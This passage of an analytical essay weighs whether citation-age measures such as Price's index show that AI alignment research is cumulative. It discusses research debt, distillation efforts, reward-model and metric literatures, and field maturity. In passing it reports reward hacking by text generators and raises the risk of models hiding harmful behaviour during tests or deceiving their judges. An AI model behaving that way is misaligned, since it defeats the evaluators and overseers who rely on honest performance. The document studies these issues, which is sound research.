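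The argument also had less evidence behind it than its three versions suggest. Zuckerman and Merton measured codification with the data Price had used to measure hardness, plus a little of their own, so their agreement with him did not independently confirm the argument.

### Agreement about new results

Stephen Cole's *The Hierarchy of the sciences?* (1983) brought together seven years of his own studies testing whether natural scientists agree with one another more than social scientists do. He distinguished a field's core, the knowledge in its undergraduate textbooks, from its research frontier, where people are still producing and disputing results. He found consensus in the core but not at the frontier, according to Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*. Peer evaluations of new research, citations and other signs differed little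 between fields at opposite ends of the usual ranking. Biancani, in *A Hard Science is Good to Find*, counts seven approaches in Cole's paper, none of which yielded a variable that reliably matched people's views of how hard a science each field is.

Recent references go to papers at the frontier, so these findings bear on the claim that cumulative fields settle results quickly. If physicists agree about new papers no more than sociologists do, quick agreement can't be why physicists cite newer ones. But Cole's results are not decisive. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, objected that tests of the ranking had usually compared few fields, which was partly why the results were contradictory and inconclusive. A study that finds no difference among a handful of fields may have compared too few.

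Cole did find a difference between textbooks, but it was the opposite of what Price's argument would suggest. According to the encyclopedia article *Hard and soft science*, textbooks in the soft sciences tended to rely on more recent work. This makes sense if the core of a hard science has been stable for decades, since a physics student can still learn from an experiment done in 1910. Price took recent references in a journal as a sign that a field had agreed on a great deal, but in a textbook they may show that it hasn't yet agreed on what every student should know.

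### Accepted results that authors still cite

In a 1985 study, Susan Cozzens looked for absorption directly by examining citation contexts, the passages in which authors mention earlier papers. According to Biancani, she followed two highly influential papers, one in neuropharmacology and one in the sociology of science. Early on, authors citing the neuropharmacology paper mentioned either its main finding or side findings and often commented on the experimental technique. Later authors settled on standard wording for the main finding, which suggests that they took it as fact. Citations of the sociology paper showed no such shift. Few authors at any time mentioned its main finding, and most used the paper as an example of a larger trend.

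Cozzens's comparison supports the idea that some fields turn findings into facts and others don't, although one paper from each field can't show how common the pattern is. It gives less support to the next step of the argument, that researchers stop citing a finding once they accept it. Later neuropharmacologists had accepted the finding but still cited the original paper. Perhaps the citations would have stopped eventually, as they have for Newton. Until then, each citation of an accepted result makes a reference list older.

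The sociology paper's fate also fits Hargens's later finding that authors in several literatures cited founding papers mainly to illustrate a general approach. Authors may go on citing such papers for decades, whatever happens to their findings.

Citation habits have moved further from the pattern the argument predicts. Milojević found that the share of older, foundational references had risen since the 1980s in all five fields she compared. If authors stopped citing old papers as soon as newer ones absorbed them, the rise would mean that all five fields had become less cumulative at about the same time. It seems more likely that authors with room for longer reference lists used some of the extra room for classics.

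### What the Coles found after allowing for size

Cole, Cole and Dietrich tested the conclusion by repeating Price's comparison and correcting for the total size of each discipline's literature. After this correction, the immediacy effect differed little between the natural and the social sciences. It varied more among journals within a field than between fields.

The spread among journals would weaken the argument even if field averages differed somewhat. Suppose one field's journals averaged five points higher on the Price index than another's, with a standard deviation of ten points in each field. If the values follow a normal curve, a journal picked at random from the higher field would score higher than one from the lower field only about 64% of the time. Using the index to tell which field a journal belonged to would be little better than guessing.

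Evans and colleagues conclude that differences in growth produced Price's ranking and that the age of citations is a poor proxy for rapid discovery. Biancani similarly calls Price's result an artefact of how much each field publishes. They are right about the ranking, but the Coles' finding does not refute the immediacy effect itself, since natural and social scientists both preferred recent work to about the same degree. Either the two groups of fields were about equally cumulative, which none of these sociologists had expected, or the effect measures something other than how cumulative a field is.

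Price's theory can still be defended, because it was about small groups of scientists, as Cozzens stresses in *Using the archive*, and the Coles had compared journals and whole disciplines. A discipline's average could hide a few tightly knit groups among many loose ones. But this defence is inconsistent with Price's own use of the index in 1970 to rank disciplines. Anyone applying the theory to alignment would also have to measure alignment's subfields separately.

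### The retreat to science and nonscience

The Coles and Dietrich did find one large gap, with two journals of English literature scoring very low on the Price index. They therefore proposed that the immediacy effect might still separate a scientific literature from an unscientific one, even if it couldn't rank the sciences by codification.

Two journals from one subject are weak evidence for a boundary around all of science, especially when the subject's scholars have to cite the old books they study. Some humanities disciplines also fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Zwaan and Nederhof, whose work Franssen and Wouters review, found that theoretical linguistics had a much higher Price index than other humanities disciplines. Calling theoretical linguistics a science to explain this result would mean using the index to correct the boundary that it was supposed to match.

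In 1972 Jones, Chapman and Woods attributed to Price a scheme in which a subject was a hard science if its Price index was about 42% or more, a soft science between 42% and 21%, and a nonscience below that. English history came out as a nonscience, "a finding which will surprise nobody". They would presumably have doubted the method if history had come out as a hard science, so the test could have taught them little. By 2014 no subfield in Zhang and Glänzel's data reached 42%, so the scheme would classify none of them as a hard science.

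The best case for the retreat is Heisey's 1980s comparison of two literatures on the Dead Sea Scrolls, with biblical archaeology as the scientific discipline and biblical criticism as the humanistic one. References in the archaeology papers were much younger, and the papers clustered in the first years after the discovery of the scrolls. Heisey concluded that a research front had formed and then died once archaeologists had solved the most important puzzles, while critics kept finding new perspectives to write about. In this case, at least, the results seem to have settled quickly. However, a rush of papers after a discovery also makes references young, so the clustering that Heisey took as evidence for Price could by itself have produced part of the difference in age.

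Even a reliable boundary would be of limited use for alignment, because it would show only whether alignment research resembles fields like literary criticism. People mostly want to know how far its results build on one another, and the Coles and Dietrich had already conceded that the index could not rank the sciences in that respect.

Cumulation may still be measurable by other means. Evans and colleagues studied the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles published from 1991 to 2011 in eight disciplines. To gauge consensus, they measured how far each discipline's language was concentrated in particular words. They then compared successive periods to see what share of the distinct words survived, and how much of the text consisted of surviving words. The natural sciences combined a stable core vocabulary with a fast turnover of words outside it, and the social sciences had less of both.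 A few disciplines did not rank as expected, but the broad division between the natural and social sciences held.

Recent references show only that a field's literature turns over quickly, so they can't establish that the field is cumulative. A field that replaces its recent literature every few years and keeps none of it will have references as young as those of a field with a solid core.

### Superseded models

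For example, a 2022 measurement of how often a particular language model gave false answers may have been accurate, but once everybody has moved to newer models, few people have a reason to cite it. In this case, which we can call replacement, citations fall off because the model has gone out of use, not because anyone has refuted the result or absorbed it into a theory.

The speed of replacement is partly known. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them, up to the end of 2025. Many papers mention a model only as background, so she used another model to sort the citing sentences, and counted a paper as adopting a model only if it used the model to produce a result. That left 22,504 papers. She defined a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stays above half its peak.

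Use of the models typically rose, peaked and fell. With each later year of release, the time to the peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. Models from 2019 peaked after about 4.0 years and those from 2022 after about 2.0. The year of release predicted a model's lifespan better than its size, its design or whether it was openly available.

The figures for the newest models are the least secure. A model released in 2023 had only three yearly counts by the end of 2025, and Trišović fitted a parabola, which can pass exactly through any three such points. The exact fit therefore confirms little. The shortening was only modestly weaker when she required longer records, though, which suggests that the direction is right even if the exact rates aren't.

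Trišović measured the use of models as research tools across all of science, so her results don't show directly how long papers about models stay in use. But she points to evidence that language models trained to judge the answers of one generation of models do poorly on the answers of later ones. A paper introducing such a judge will lose its practical value when the models change. She contrasts this with genome reference assemblies and versioned databases, which last long enough for methods to stabilise around them, and leaves open whether models have begun to change too quickly for that to happen.

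A field can be cumulative even when the models it studies keep being replaced. Someone who tests five successive models with the same method may learn how a fault changes with scale, and that finding remains useful after all five have been replaced. The findings that were only about one model do not. If most of a field's papers contain only findings of that kind, its references will be recent but it will accumulate little knowledge.

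### Fashion

Researchers can also abandon a topic even though the thing they study has not changed. If a community moved to a new topic every three years and cited only papers on the current one, no reference would be more than two years old. Its Price index would be 100%, although it never carried a result from one topic to the next. Real fashions are less complete, but they also make references more recent.

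Heisey thought the archaeologists he studied had stopped writing because they had solved their main puzzles, whereas followers of a fashion stop because something else has become more interesting. In both cases a burst of mutually citing papers ends abruptly, so telling them apart requires finding out what later authors do with the old results. If the results have become accepted as facts, later papers will use them, with a short formula like the one Cozzens found or with no citation at all. After a fashion, later authors are more likely to drop the old questions or start on them again from the beginning.

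Searching for words that stay in use, as Evans and colleagues did, could also help identify replacement. A field that merely follows new models would probably have a rapidly changing vocabulary with little stable core. Model names would have to be excluded from the count first, because they change with every release and would make any such field look like a fast-moving science.

### Whether alignment results are checked

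The first step of Price's argument is a strong assumption in alignment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI research has to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that a system won't do certain things even under pressure. One successful demonstration is enough to show a capability, but a later test can still disprove a claim that a harmful behaviour is absent, and a capable model might hide the behaviour during testing. Findings of absence should therefore settle slowly, and a field that cited only the latest ones would be moving on before it knew whether they were right.

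Navaie also tried to measure how much checking there is. He coded ten papers as a pilot for a larger preregistered study: four on reinforcement learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) and other safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of models, and one on robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim, but nine contained a substantive discussion of limitations.

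When there are no positive cases among n papers, the 95% interval that Navaie used has an upper end of 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 27.8% for ten papers. If the true share were 27.8%, a random sample of ten would contain no positive cases about 4% of the time. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The interval does exclude a share of one half, but not one in five, and it assumes that the ten papers are a fair sample. Navaie was also the only coder, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have disagreed with him.

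The pilot has a larger problem as a test of cumulation. A paper that announces a new result can hardly cite an independent replication of it, because usually nobody outside the team has seen the result yet. New papers in well-established sciences would often score zero too, and Navaie had no comparison group. Price's argument depends on whether anyone checks a result after it is published and before others build on it. To find out, one would have to take the papers that alignment researchers cite for support and look for replications published before the citing paper. The pilot does show that authors rarely arrange an outside check before they publish, but it does not count later checks.

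### Learning from human preferences

Some alignment research does build step by step, most clearly the work behind reward models. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which behaviour was better. They fitted a reward model to the choices and trained the program to score well on it, so nobody had to write a formula for good behaviour.

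In 2019 a group at OpenAI applied the method to text with GPT-2, an early language model. It worked badly for summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the people judging the summaries liked this, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The next OpenAI group, in 2020, worked much more closely with its judges to align their standards with the researchers'. People then preferred the model's summaries to ones written by humans. The group also found that training too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

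Later work followed up both the success and the overtraining problem. In 2022 OpenAI used the same procedure to train a model to follow instructions in general, and people preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. In the same year, three OpenAI researchers, two of whom had also worked on the instruction-following paper, measured the overtraining problem. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained against smaller reward models that imitated it, and found that the large model's score first rose and then fell. In 2023 academic researchers led by Thomas Coste used this set-up, saw the same rise and fall in their own models, and reduced the damage by combining several reward models.

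Each group started from a result or defect that its predecessors had reported, and the method outlasted every model they had tried it on, which replacement can't explain. But for the first five years this line of work came mostly from one company, and Christiano was an author of the main papers that developed the method in 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022. Price's N-ray plot showed how much of an apparent front can consist of people citing themselves. Coste's work is therefore a more valuable check than its place at the end of the line suggests, because it came from people with no stake in the earlier results. Even so, the accumulated knowledge is about how to train models towards answers that people prefer, and how that goes wrong. The experiments did not test whether the same training would control a system able to deceive its judges.

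The Price index would be a poor guide to this line of work. A 2025 paper that cited one paper for each of the six steps would have references aged 8, 6, 5, 3, 3 and 2 years, and an index of 67%. If it cited only the last three, relying on them to cover the earlier findings, its index would be 100%, even though it would build on the same chain of results.

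## Research debt and forgotten work

An author who cites only the latest papers on reward models loses little if those papers pass on what the earlier ones found. Price and the sociologists of the 1970s had this in mind when they took recent references as a sign that a field was building on its earlier results. But the reference list would look the same if the author had never heard of the earlier papers, or had tried to read them and given up.

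### Missing interpretive labour

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay about papers that people give up on, compares learning a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes a little taller. People take pride in the climb, although good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make it much easier. Passing an idea from one person to another always takes effort, which the essay calls interpretive labour, and the less of it the explainer does, the more each reader has to do. Research debt accumulates when explainers leave this work undone.

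The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page quotes the essay's list of four forms of debt:

- **Poor exposition:** nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea.
- **Undigested ideas:** an idea is still in its rough first form because nobody has found the right analogies or language for it.
- **Bad abstractions and notation:** a field gets stuck with the first formalism that someone came up with. Physicists still call an object with extra electrons negative.
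- **Noise:** so many papers compete for attention that nobody can filter or summarise them. Olah and Carter think this is the main way experts experience debt.

Better writing would fix only poor exposition. Digesting an idea often means changing it, which, according to the essay, can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. For that reason, it argues, neither a lone textbook author nor a hired non-expert could clear a field's research debt.

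Good explanation saves more time in larger fields. If N researchers all want to follow one another's work, each spends roughly *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours, where *a* is the time spent explaining their own ideas and *b* is the time needed to understand one colleague's. Suppose *a* is 5 hours and *b* is 2 hours. If everyone spends 10 more hours on explanation and this reduces *b* to 1 hour, the total stays at 25 hours each in a group of 11, but falls from 205 hours to 115 in a group of 101. A researcher with only 115 hours could follow 100 colleagues who explain themselves well but only 55 who don't. Olah and Carter argue that beyond some size people cope by specialising, and the field fragments.

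### Absorbed, lost or unexplained

Research debt, codification and citation amnesia can all make reference lists younger. In a codified field, authors use an old result without needing the paper it came from. Under citation amnesia, which Singh et al. and Wahle et al. feared in NLP, authors leave out good, relevant work because it is old. Under research debt, people may know that the old work exists, but they learn from and cite newer papers because those are the ones they can follow.

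| | Codification | Citation amnesia | Research debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became of the old result | Later work absorbed it | Later authors lost it | Nobody explained it properly |
| How recent papers treat it | They state or use it correctly, often without a reference | They leave it out or present it as new | Insiders get it right, newcomers are vague or wrong |
| Reviews and textbooks | They exist and teach the result | They may exist, but few people read them | They are missing, poor or out of date |
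| Rediscovery of known problems | Rare | Common, and few people notice | Common among newcomers, and experts recognise it |

Checking for these signs requires reading the papers, because a missing reference is weak evidence by itself. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, used machine learning to search the full text of papers for "hidden citations", places where an author clearly credits a discovery without citing the publication behind it. For influential discoveries, hidden citations outnumbered ordinary ones. So an author who leaves out a famous paper may well know its result. If a 2026 paper correctly warns that training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, its author has learned what the earlier experiments showed, even if the paper doesn't cite them.

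The other two signs, reviews and rediscovery, have weaknesses too. A review shows that somebody explained the older work, but researchers may not have read the review. Rediscovery also happens in healthy fields, when two groups find the same thing within a few months. It points to amnesia or debt only if the older result had been public for some time and the later authors could have found it.

Research debt can also lead to forgotten work, because an idea that only a few people understand will disappear when those people move to other projects.

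### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Gehrmann argues that research on reward models repeated mistakes that people working on evaluation metrics already knew about. Both groups build systems that score a model's output, so he expected them to cite each other often.

He sorted the cited papers by field, using signal words in their titles and abstracts: "metric" for evaluation metrics, "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models, and "judge" for language models used as judges. Fewer than 10% of all references went from one field to another. Papers on metrics gave 15–20% of their references to their own field, at most about half the share that reward-model papers gave to theirs. Reward-model papers cited mainly machine learning conferences, while metric papers spread their references more evenly across machine learning, NLP and computer vision.

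The 10% figure is probably too low. Gehrmann chose signal words that avoid false matches but miss some papers, and he left out "evaluation" because nearly every paper reports one. A paper on scoring summaries that never uses the word "metric" therefore doesn't count. He advises caution about the exact numbers. There is also no baseline. If metric papers were 5% of everything that a reward-model author might usefully cite, a share of 8% would show close attention to them. The citation counts are compatible with a separation between the fields, but what the papers left out is stronger evidence.

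Checking how papers restate older results turns up more omissions than errors. Gureja and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that asks a model which of two translations human raters preferred. Large language models did worse on the hard cases, and the team concluded that these cases needed more sophisticated mechanisms. They hadn't tested any of the metrics translation researchers had developed for this purpose. Gehrmann tried one of them, CometKiwi, a 2022 model with 550 million parameters. On translations from English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, the better of the two large models he compared it with. On translations into German, it scored 68%, one point below the best.

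Gehrmann takes this to show that the sophisticated mechanisms already existed, but his claim holds only for translation out of English. On translations into English, CometKiwi got 59% for both languages, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o got 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. Averaged over all four directions, CometKiwi is about four points behind GPT-4o. Still, anyone proposing new mechanisms for judging translation into Chinese would want to know that a three-year-old model did better than the models on the list.

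Gehrmann's second experiment tested how well language models and a metric trained for the task judge whether a summary is supported by the article it summarises. The metric's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while the language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 0.50. The comparison favours the metric, because its training data came from the same benchmark. Other researchers have found the opposite in similar set-ups, and newer models may have closed the gap, so he leaves open which works better.

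There are clearer cases of rediscovered problems. Before learned reward models became common, researchers trained text generators to score well on measures of word overlap with a human-written answer. The generators learned to write clumsy text that scored highly, an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking. Researchers tried mixing in ordinary training or adding hand-made rewards, and scores based on meaning later reduced the problem. Learned reward models had the same weakness. Some give higher scores to longer or more confident answers, or put style ahead of content. In 2019, Sun and colleagues discussed the pitfalls of comparing summarisers whose outputs differ in length, four years before Saito and colleagues reported that language models used as judges favour wordy answers.

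Another pitfall is poor calibration, where the size of a score isn't meaningful. Some training methods use the difference in score between a good and a bad answer, so a model that ranks the two correctly but exaggerates the gap can still distort training. Metrics researchers know that their scores are often badly calibrated. According to Gehrmann, the main reward-model benchmarks check only whether the model picks the best answer, so the problem can go unnoticed.

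Some of this repetition was unavoidable. A formula that counts matching words and a neural network trained on people's preferences can both be biased towards length, but the causes differ, and somebody had to check whether the new systems had the bias. Researchers could have learned from the older literature to check early.

The episode is hard to call codification, since authors who had absorbed the work on metrics would have used it as a baseline. Poor explanation doesn't fit well either, because translation researchers have run a public competition to compare their metrics every year since about 2007, which is more organisation than most of alignment has. Using different names for the same method, which Gehrmann also complains about, does count as research debt. Amnesia looks closest, but CometKiwi was only three years old, and authors don't usually overlook a paper that recent because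 of its age. They seem to have missed it because it belonged to a neighbouring field.

Reading only new papers does not seem to explain the separation between reward-model research and the metrics literature. The share of reward-model references to papers more than three years old fell every year, while the pattern of citations between fields stayed stable from 2021 to 2025. If reading only new papers were the cause, the separation should have widened as the references got younger.

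### How many reviews would Price have wanted?

A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 and classed 2,328 as AI safety. With this as a rough count of alignment papers, Price's rule of a review after every 30 or 40 papers would require 58 to 78 reviews.

The count also illustrates noise. There were 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. At two hours each, reading them all would have taken 96 hours in 2022 and nearly 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks, in 2025.

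Price's fronts were narrow strips, so it makes more sense to apply his rule to individual topics than to safety as a whole. Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, had 657 papers and would need 16 to 22 reviews. Alignment training, which includes work on reward models, had 457 and would need 11 to 15. There were only 34 papers on scheming and deception, enough for one review, and nine on control, the attempt to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

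Nobody seems to have counted the field's reviews in the same way, but it does have some. In 2023, Casper and colleagues published a long survey of the problems with learning from human feedback, and Gehrmann's paper is partly a survey. Other reviews appear on the forums. Larks, a pseudonymous forum writer, reviewed the year's alignment research every December from 2016 to 2021, and since 2023 Gavin Leech and collaborators have published "shallow reviews" that list who is working on what. The Alignment Forum has about 30 posts tagged "distillation", its word for making a difficult subject easier to understand. Several explain theories that have hardly any conference papers, such as infra-Bayesianism and shard theory. The forum also has Neel Nanda's annotated list of his favourite interpretability papers.

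That is probably fewer reviews than Price's rule would require, but the rule may not apply here. Price based it on the N-ray literature, which had only one review per 50 papers. At that rate, the conference papers would need only 47 reviews. The N-ray reviews also had only about 49 references each, while a modern survey may cite several hundred papers. If each survey covered 250 of the conference papers, nine or ten surveys could cover them all, although each paper might get only a sentence.

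The conference count is also a poor base. It leaves out workshop papers, forum posts and preprints that never reached a conference, which would raise the number of reviews required. But many of the 2,328 papers test particular models that people will soon stop using, and nobody needs a review of those. Producing 70 reviews would also add to the papers researchers have to sort through, and by Price's rule those reviews would need one or two reviews of their own.

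### Distill

Olah and Carter's essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found for interactive articles and clear explanations of machine learning. They thought plenty of people wanted to write such work but had no career path, because colleagues didn't see it as a real contribution to research. A journal would let explanations count as publications.

At first it seemed to work. By August 2018, according to Distill (2018), it had attracted over a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations each. The editors noted that this would put it in the top 2% of journals but called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a small journal can more easily publish only papers that have an impact. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), a Distill contributor reported often learning as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers. This is an enthusiast's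 opinion, and nobody tested it.

Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus in July 2021. Distill (2021) explains that they no longer believed in the theory behind it, because liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones didn't change their minds when a journal published them. The editors now thought the main obstacle was the work itself, which takes a lot of time and a rare combination of scientific and design skills. The volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, about as long as it takes to write a short article. They were also mentoring authors they might later have to reject, and several editors burned out. They planned a one-year break, but Distill still describes the hiatus as indefinite and accepts no submissions.

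Distill's closure is informative because its founders had tried to remove what they thought caused research debt, and they mostly learned that they had the wrong cause. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) still describes the problem as serious in machine learning, where new methods appear quickly and there are few authoritative sources, and suggests that new interfaces and technologies could help readers.

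### The call for distillers

In April 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *Call For Distillers* on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. He wrote that many technical alignment researchers explain their work badly, and that explaining takes time even for those who do it well. He had published one of his own posts two months after working out the rough mathematics. He wanted some people to specialise in explaining, either independently or attached to a particular researcher, and thought the scarce skills were finding new examples and extracting the core intuition from a mathematical argument.

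The response was quick. A student contest that spring drew 48 entries, which alignment researchers judged. In September, *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* announced a six-week course for groups of three or four participants and a facilitator. The course borrowed its structure from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an existing reading course for newcomers.

There is little evidence of what the contest achieved. Its organiser judged it largely by whether it brought students into the field. It took roughly 130 to 150 hours to run, or about three hours per entry, whereas Distill's editors could spend 50 hours on one article. The contest was therefore a way to find people with little organising time, but this doesn't show that researchers understood anything better afterwards.

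A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that some of the new distillations, which were meant to reduce research debt, were great and many were weak. People often write distillations while they are still learning a subject, and the many beginners' explanations make the good ones harder to find. Another researcher on the forum said that most distillations there, including his own, had been useful as exercises for their writers but useless to nearly everybody else. Wentworth came to agree that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck, though he thought it had been worth writing because it took him little effort.

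Both efforts were limited by how few people can explain hard research well, and neither a journal nor a contest produces more of them quickly. Courses may do more about poor exposition, since a good reading list lets a newcomer skip much of the bad writing. But a reading list doesn't help with ideas that nobody has digested yet.

### Condensing too early

Some research debt may be acceptable. Olah and Carter themselves say that young ideas naturally go through a stage of debt, like early prototypes in engineering, and object only to stopping there. The case for waiting is partly that an explanation can take more time to write than it saves. Olah estimated that his average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 28 hours in total. But Distill's editors observed that thousands of papers have an audience of a handful of researchers. If a careful explanation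 takes 50 hours and saves 20 readers an hour each, it takes 30 more hours than it saves. Trišović found that scientists soon move on to newer language models, so a result about one model may also lose its readers before the explanation is ready.

More worryingly, a summary can entrench bad concepts. Gehrmann describes something similar in the evaluation of generated text, which is better organised than reward modelling but where researchers keep using outdated default models and benchmarks. He would like them to follow the reward modellers, who switch to better models as they appear. He also recommends against merging the two fields, because everyone would then optimise for a few shared benchmarks.

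But a field can also get stuck when nobody condenses its work. The essay counts bad first formalisms as a form of debt, and they persist because each new author copies the last one's notation. Someone who compares several papers is more likely to notice that they use one word for different things, or that one of them is wrong. Two of the better-known posts under the forum's distillation tag, on natural abstractions and on shard theory, each summarize the theory and criticize it, which is a sensible way to condense ideas that may not last.

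The argument for waiting is strongest for results about particular models and for theories whose basic terms are still changing. It is much weaker for the biases of automatic judges, because researchers have found a preference for length or style in successive generations of scoring systems. A newcomer building the next one would save time by starting from a list of faults to test for.

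## Field maturity, preprints and blog posts

Textbooks, which can give newcomers a list of known faults to work through, are one sign that a field is mature. Other signs are agreement on problems and methods, journals or conferences that have reviewed the field's work for years, and working links to older disciplines. A field can have some of these without the others, and the age of its references doesn't reliably indicate any of them.

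Thomas Kuhn called a field's agreement on problems and methods a paradigm. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he argued that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that researchers in the field already consider pressing, after which most of them adopt it and work out the details. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, is an example of a field with a paradigm. A trained reader can recognise the main result of a new paper as, say, a lower bound or a faster algorithm, and knows how such results fit into the field.

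Particle physics, where preprints circulate quickly, scores near the top of the Price index. Mathematics scores near the bottom because its theorems last, although both fields have paradigms, long-established journals and many textbooks.

### The oldest paper a new field can cite

A new field also has a high Price index, because it has no old papers of its own to cite. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the yearly number had been growing since 2016. If alignment began in that year, all the alignment work cited in a 2021 paper would be at most five years old, and the Price index of those references would be 100%. Some influential works are older, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but there are too few to lower the index much.

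By 2026 the limit had risen to ten years. If authors cite at random from a literature that began L years ago and doubles every D years, the share of references up to five years old is

(1 − 2^(−5/D)) / (1 − 2^(−L/D)).

For a ten-year-old literature, this gives a share of 85% if the literature doubles every two years and 56% if it doubles every 13.5 years. If the field published the same number of papers every year, the share would be 50%, still above the 42% around which Price's social sciences clustered. After 20 years at that constant rate, the share would fall to 25%, whether or not researchers had reached any consensus.

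References to older disciplines have no such limit, so they are a better guide to a young field's maturity. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and interest in writing them for advanced AI systems has grown since 2024.

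The paper's reference list has 85 entries, of which 59 are no more than five years old. That gives a Price index of 69%, about what Price found for physics and biochemistry in 1970. The other 26 all come from safety engineering rather than alignment research, and the oldest is a 1993 article on software reliability. The index does not show this division, and a paper with the same score could cite no safety engineering.

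Even a count of older references would not show whether the researchers had understood them. Every alignment safety-case document that Feakins and colleagues surveyed drew on safety engineering in some form, but they think most of this work missed the point of the method. Researchers typically wait until a model is finished, then argue that tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, engineers begin the safety argument at the design stage and continue it until the aircraft goes out of service, so it rests on how they built the aircraft as well as on test results.

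As safety-assurance researchers, Feakins and colleagues naturally value the field's methods, but they accept that many of its quantitative techniques may not work for systems as unpredictable as large language models. Aviation engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie likewise doesn't think alignment researchers can calculate an equivalent figure, because they have no failure statistics and can't list all the ways a system might fail. He thinks they can still borrow the principle that worse possible outcomes call for stronger evidence.

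### The claim that alignment has no paradigm

Many people in the field call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", including John Wentworth, whose guide for newcomers, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, has a section called "Preparadigmicity". He argues that researchers lack a shared way of framing the problem, so newcomers have to spend a lot of effort explaining their own approach, tools and strategy. He sees this as a reason to work independently, since the field needs new approaches.

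In a discussion of the guide, Wentworth described talking with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about how each would judge applications for research grants. They expected to rank the applications quite differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved money at all. One would expect two capable people to differ this way in a field without a paradigm, though Wentworth and Hubinger were guessing and didn't carry out the comparison.

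Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), consider a simple definition of AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this if asked, but that the same people often treat some research that fits the definition as marginal or as not safety research at all. This is weaker evidence than disagreement about methods, because two researchers can agree on how to test whether a model deceives its users while disagreeing about whether work on biased hiring software belongs to the same field.

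*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that technical capabilities have outpaced scientific understanding across AI as a whole. It calls for definitions of terms such as "alignment" that would let people assess systems reliably, and treats rigour as a precondition of maturity. If this is right, alignment researchers can't adopt a paradigm from the rest of AI, because AI doesn't have a settled one either.

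Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue instead that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They mapped the terms that appear together in the titles and abstracts of the papers they studied and found four clusters, each with an older counterpart. Safe reinforcement learning, for example, resembles control theory, and work on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, resembles cybersecurity. On this account, much of the field inherited its problems and methods, so it didn't have to invent a paradigm.

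But their search terms favoured this result. They searched for "safe", "robust" and "align", with their variants, alongside terms for AI. "Robust" brings in a large literature on classifiers that cope with bad data, and the largest group of papers addressed the risk of noise and outliers. Statisticians and engineers were working on that problem long before anyone spoke of alignment. Wentworth was writing about the much smaller literature on the theory of alignment and of agents, so both claims could be true.

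The field's maturity probably varies by subfield. Some researchers on the forums consider interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check) less pre-paradigmatic than theory, because many people can work on them in parallel. Navaie's ten-paper pilot suggests that standards of evidence differ too. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, while none of the six on human feedback and models' internal workings did. But those four papers were about adversarial testing, so the difference is less striking than it looks.

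Another contributor thinks Wentworth's advice gets Kuhn wrong. An approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with rival approaches already think important, not by researchers explaining their approaches to one another until they converge. So a researcher should find out what those problems are and work on them. By this test, training models on human preferences is the nearest thing alignment has to a paradigm, since AI companies adopted it widely. But it hasn't solved the problem that worries many other researchers most, which is how to control a system that might deceive its judges. Others doubt the test is worth applying, because they know of no study that has checked Kuhn's scheme against data on science since the 1960s.

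The age of references can't settle whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic, because both sides would predict recent references. One forum writer reasoned that if the field is pre-paradigmatic, people will eventually throw away at least 80% of its output. Discarding old work makes reference lists younger, but so does rapid progress within an established paradigm.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Contact with neighbouring research is another sign of maturity, and bibliometricians can measure it without using reference ages. The nearest neighbour of AI safety is AI ethics, whose researchers mainly study fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI, while safety researchers put more weight on loss of control and catastrophic risk. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often the two groups write papers together.

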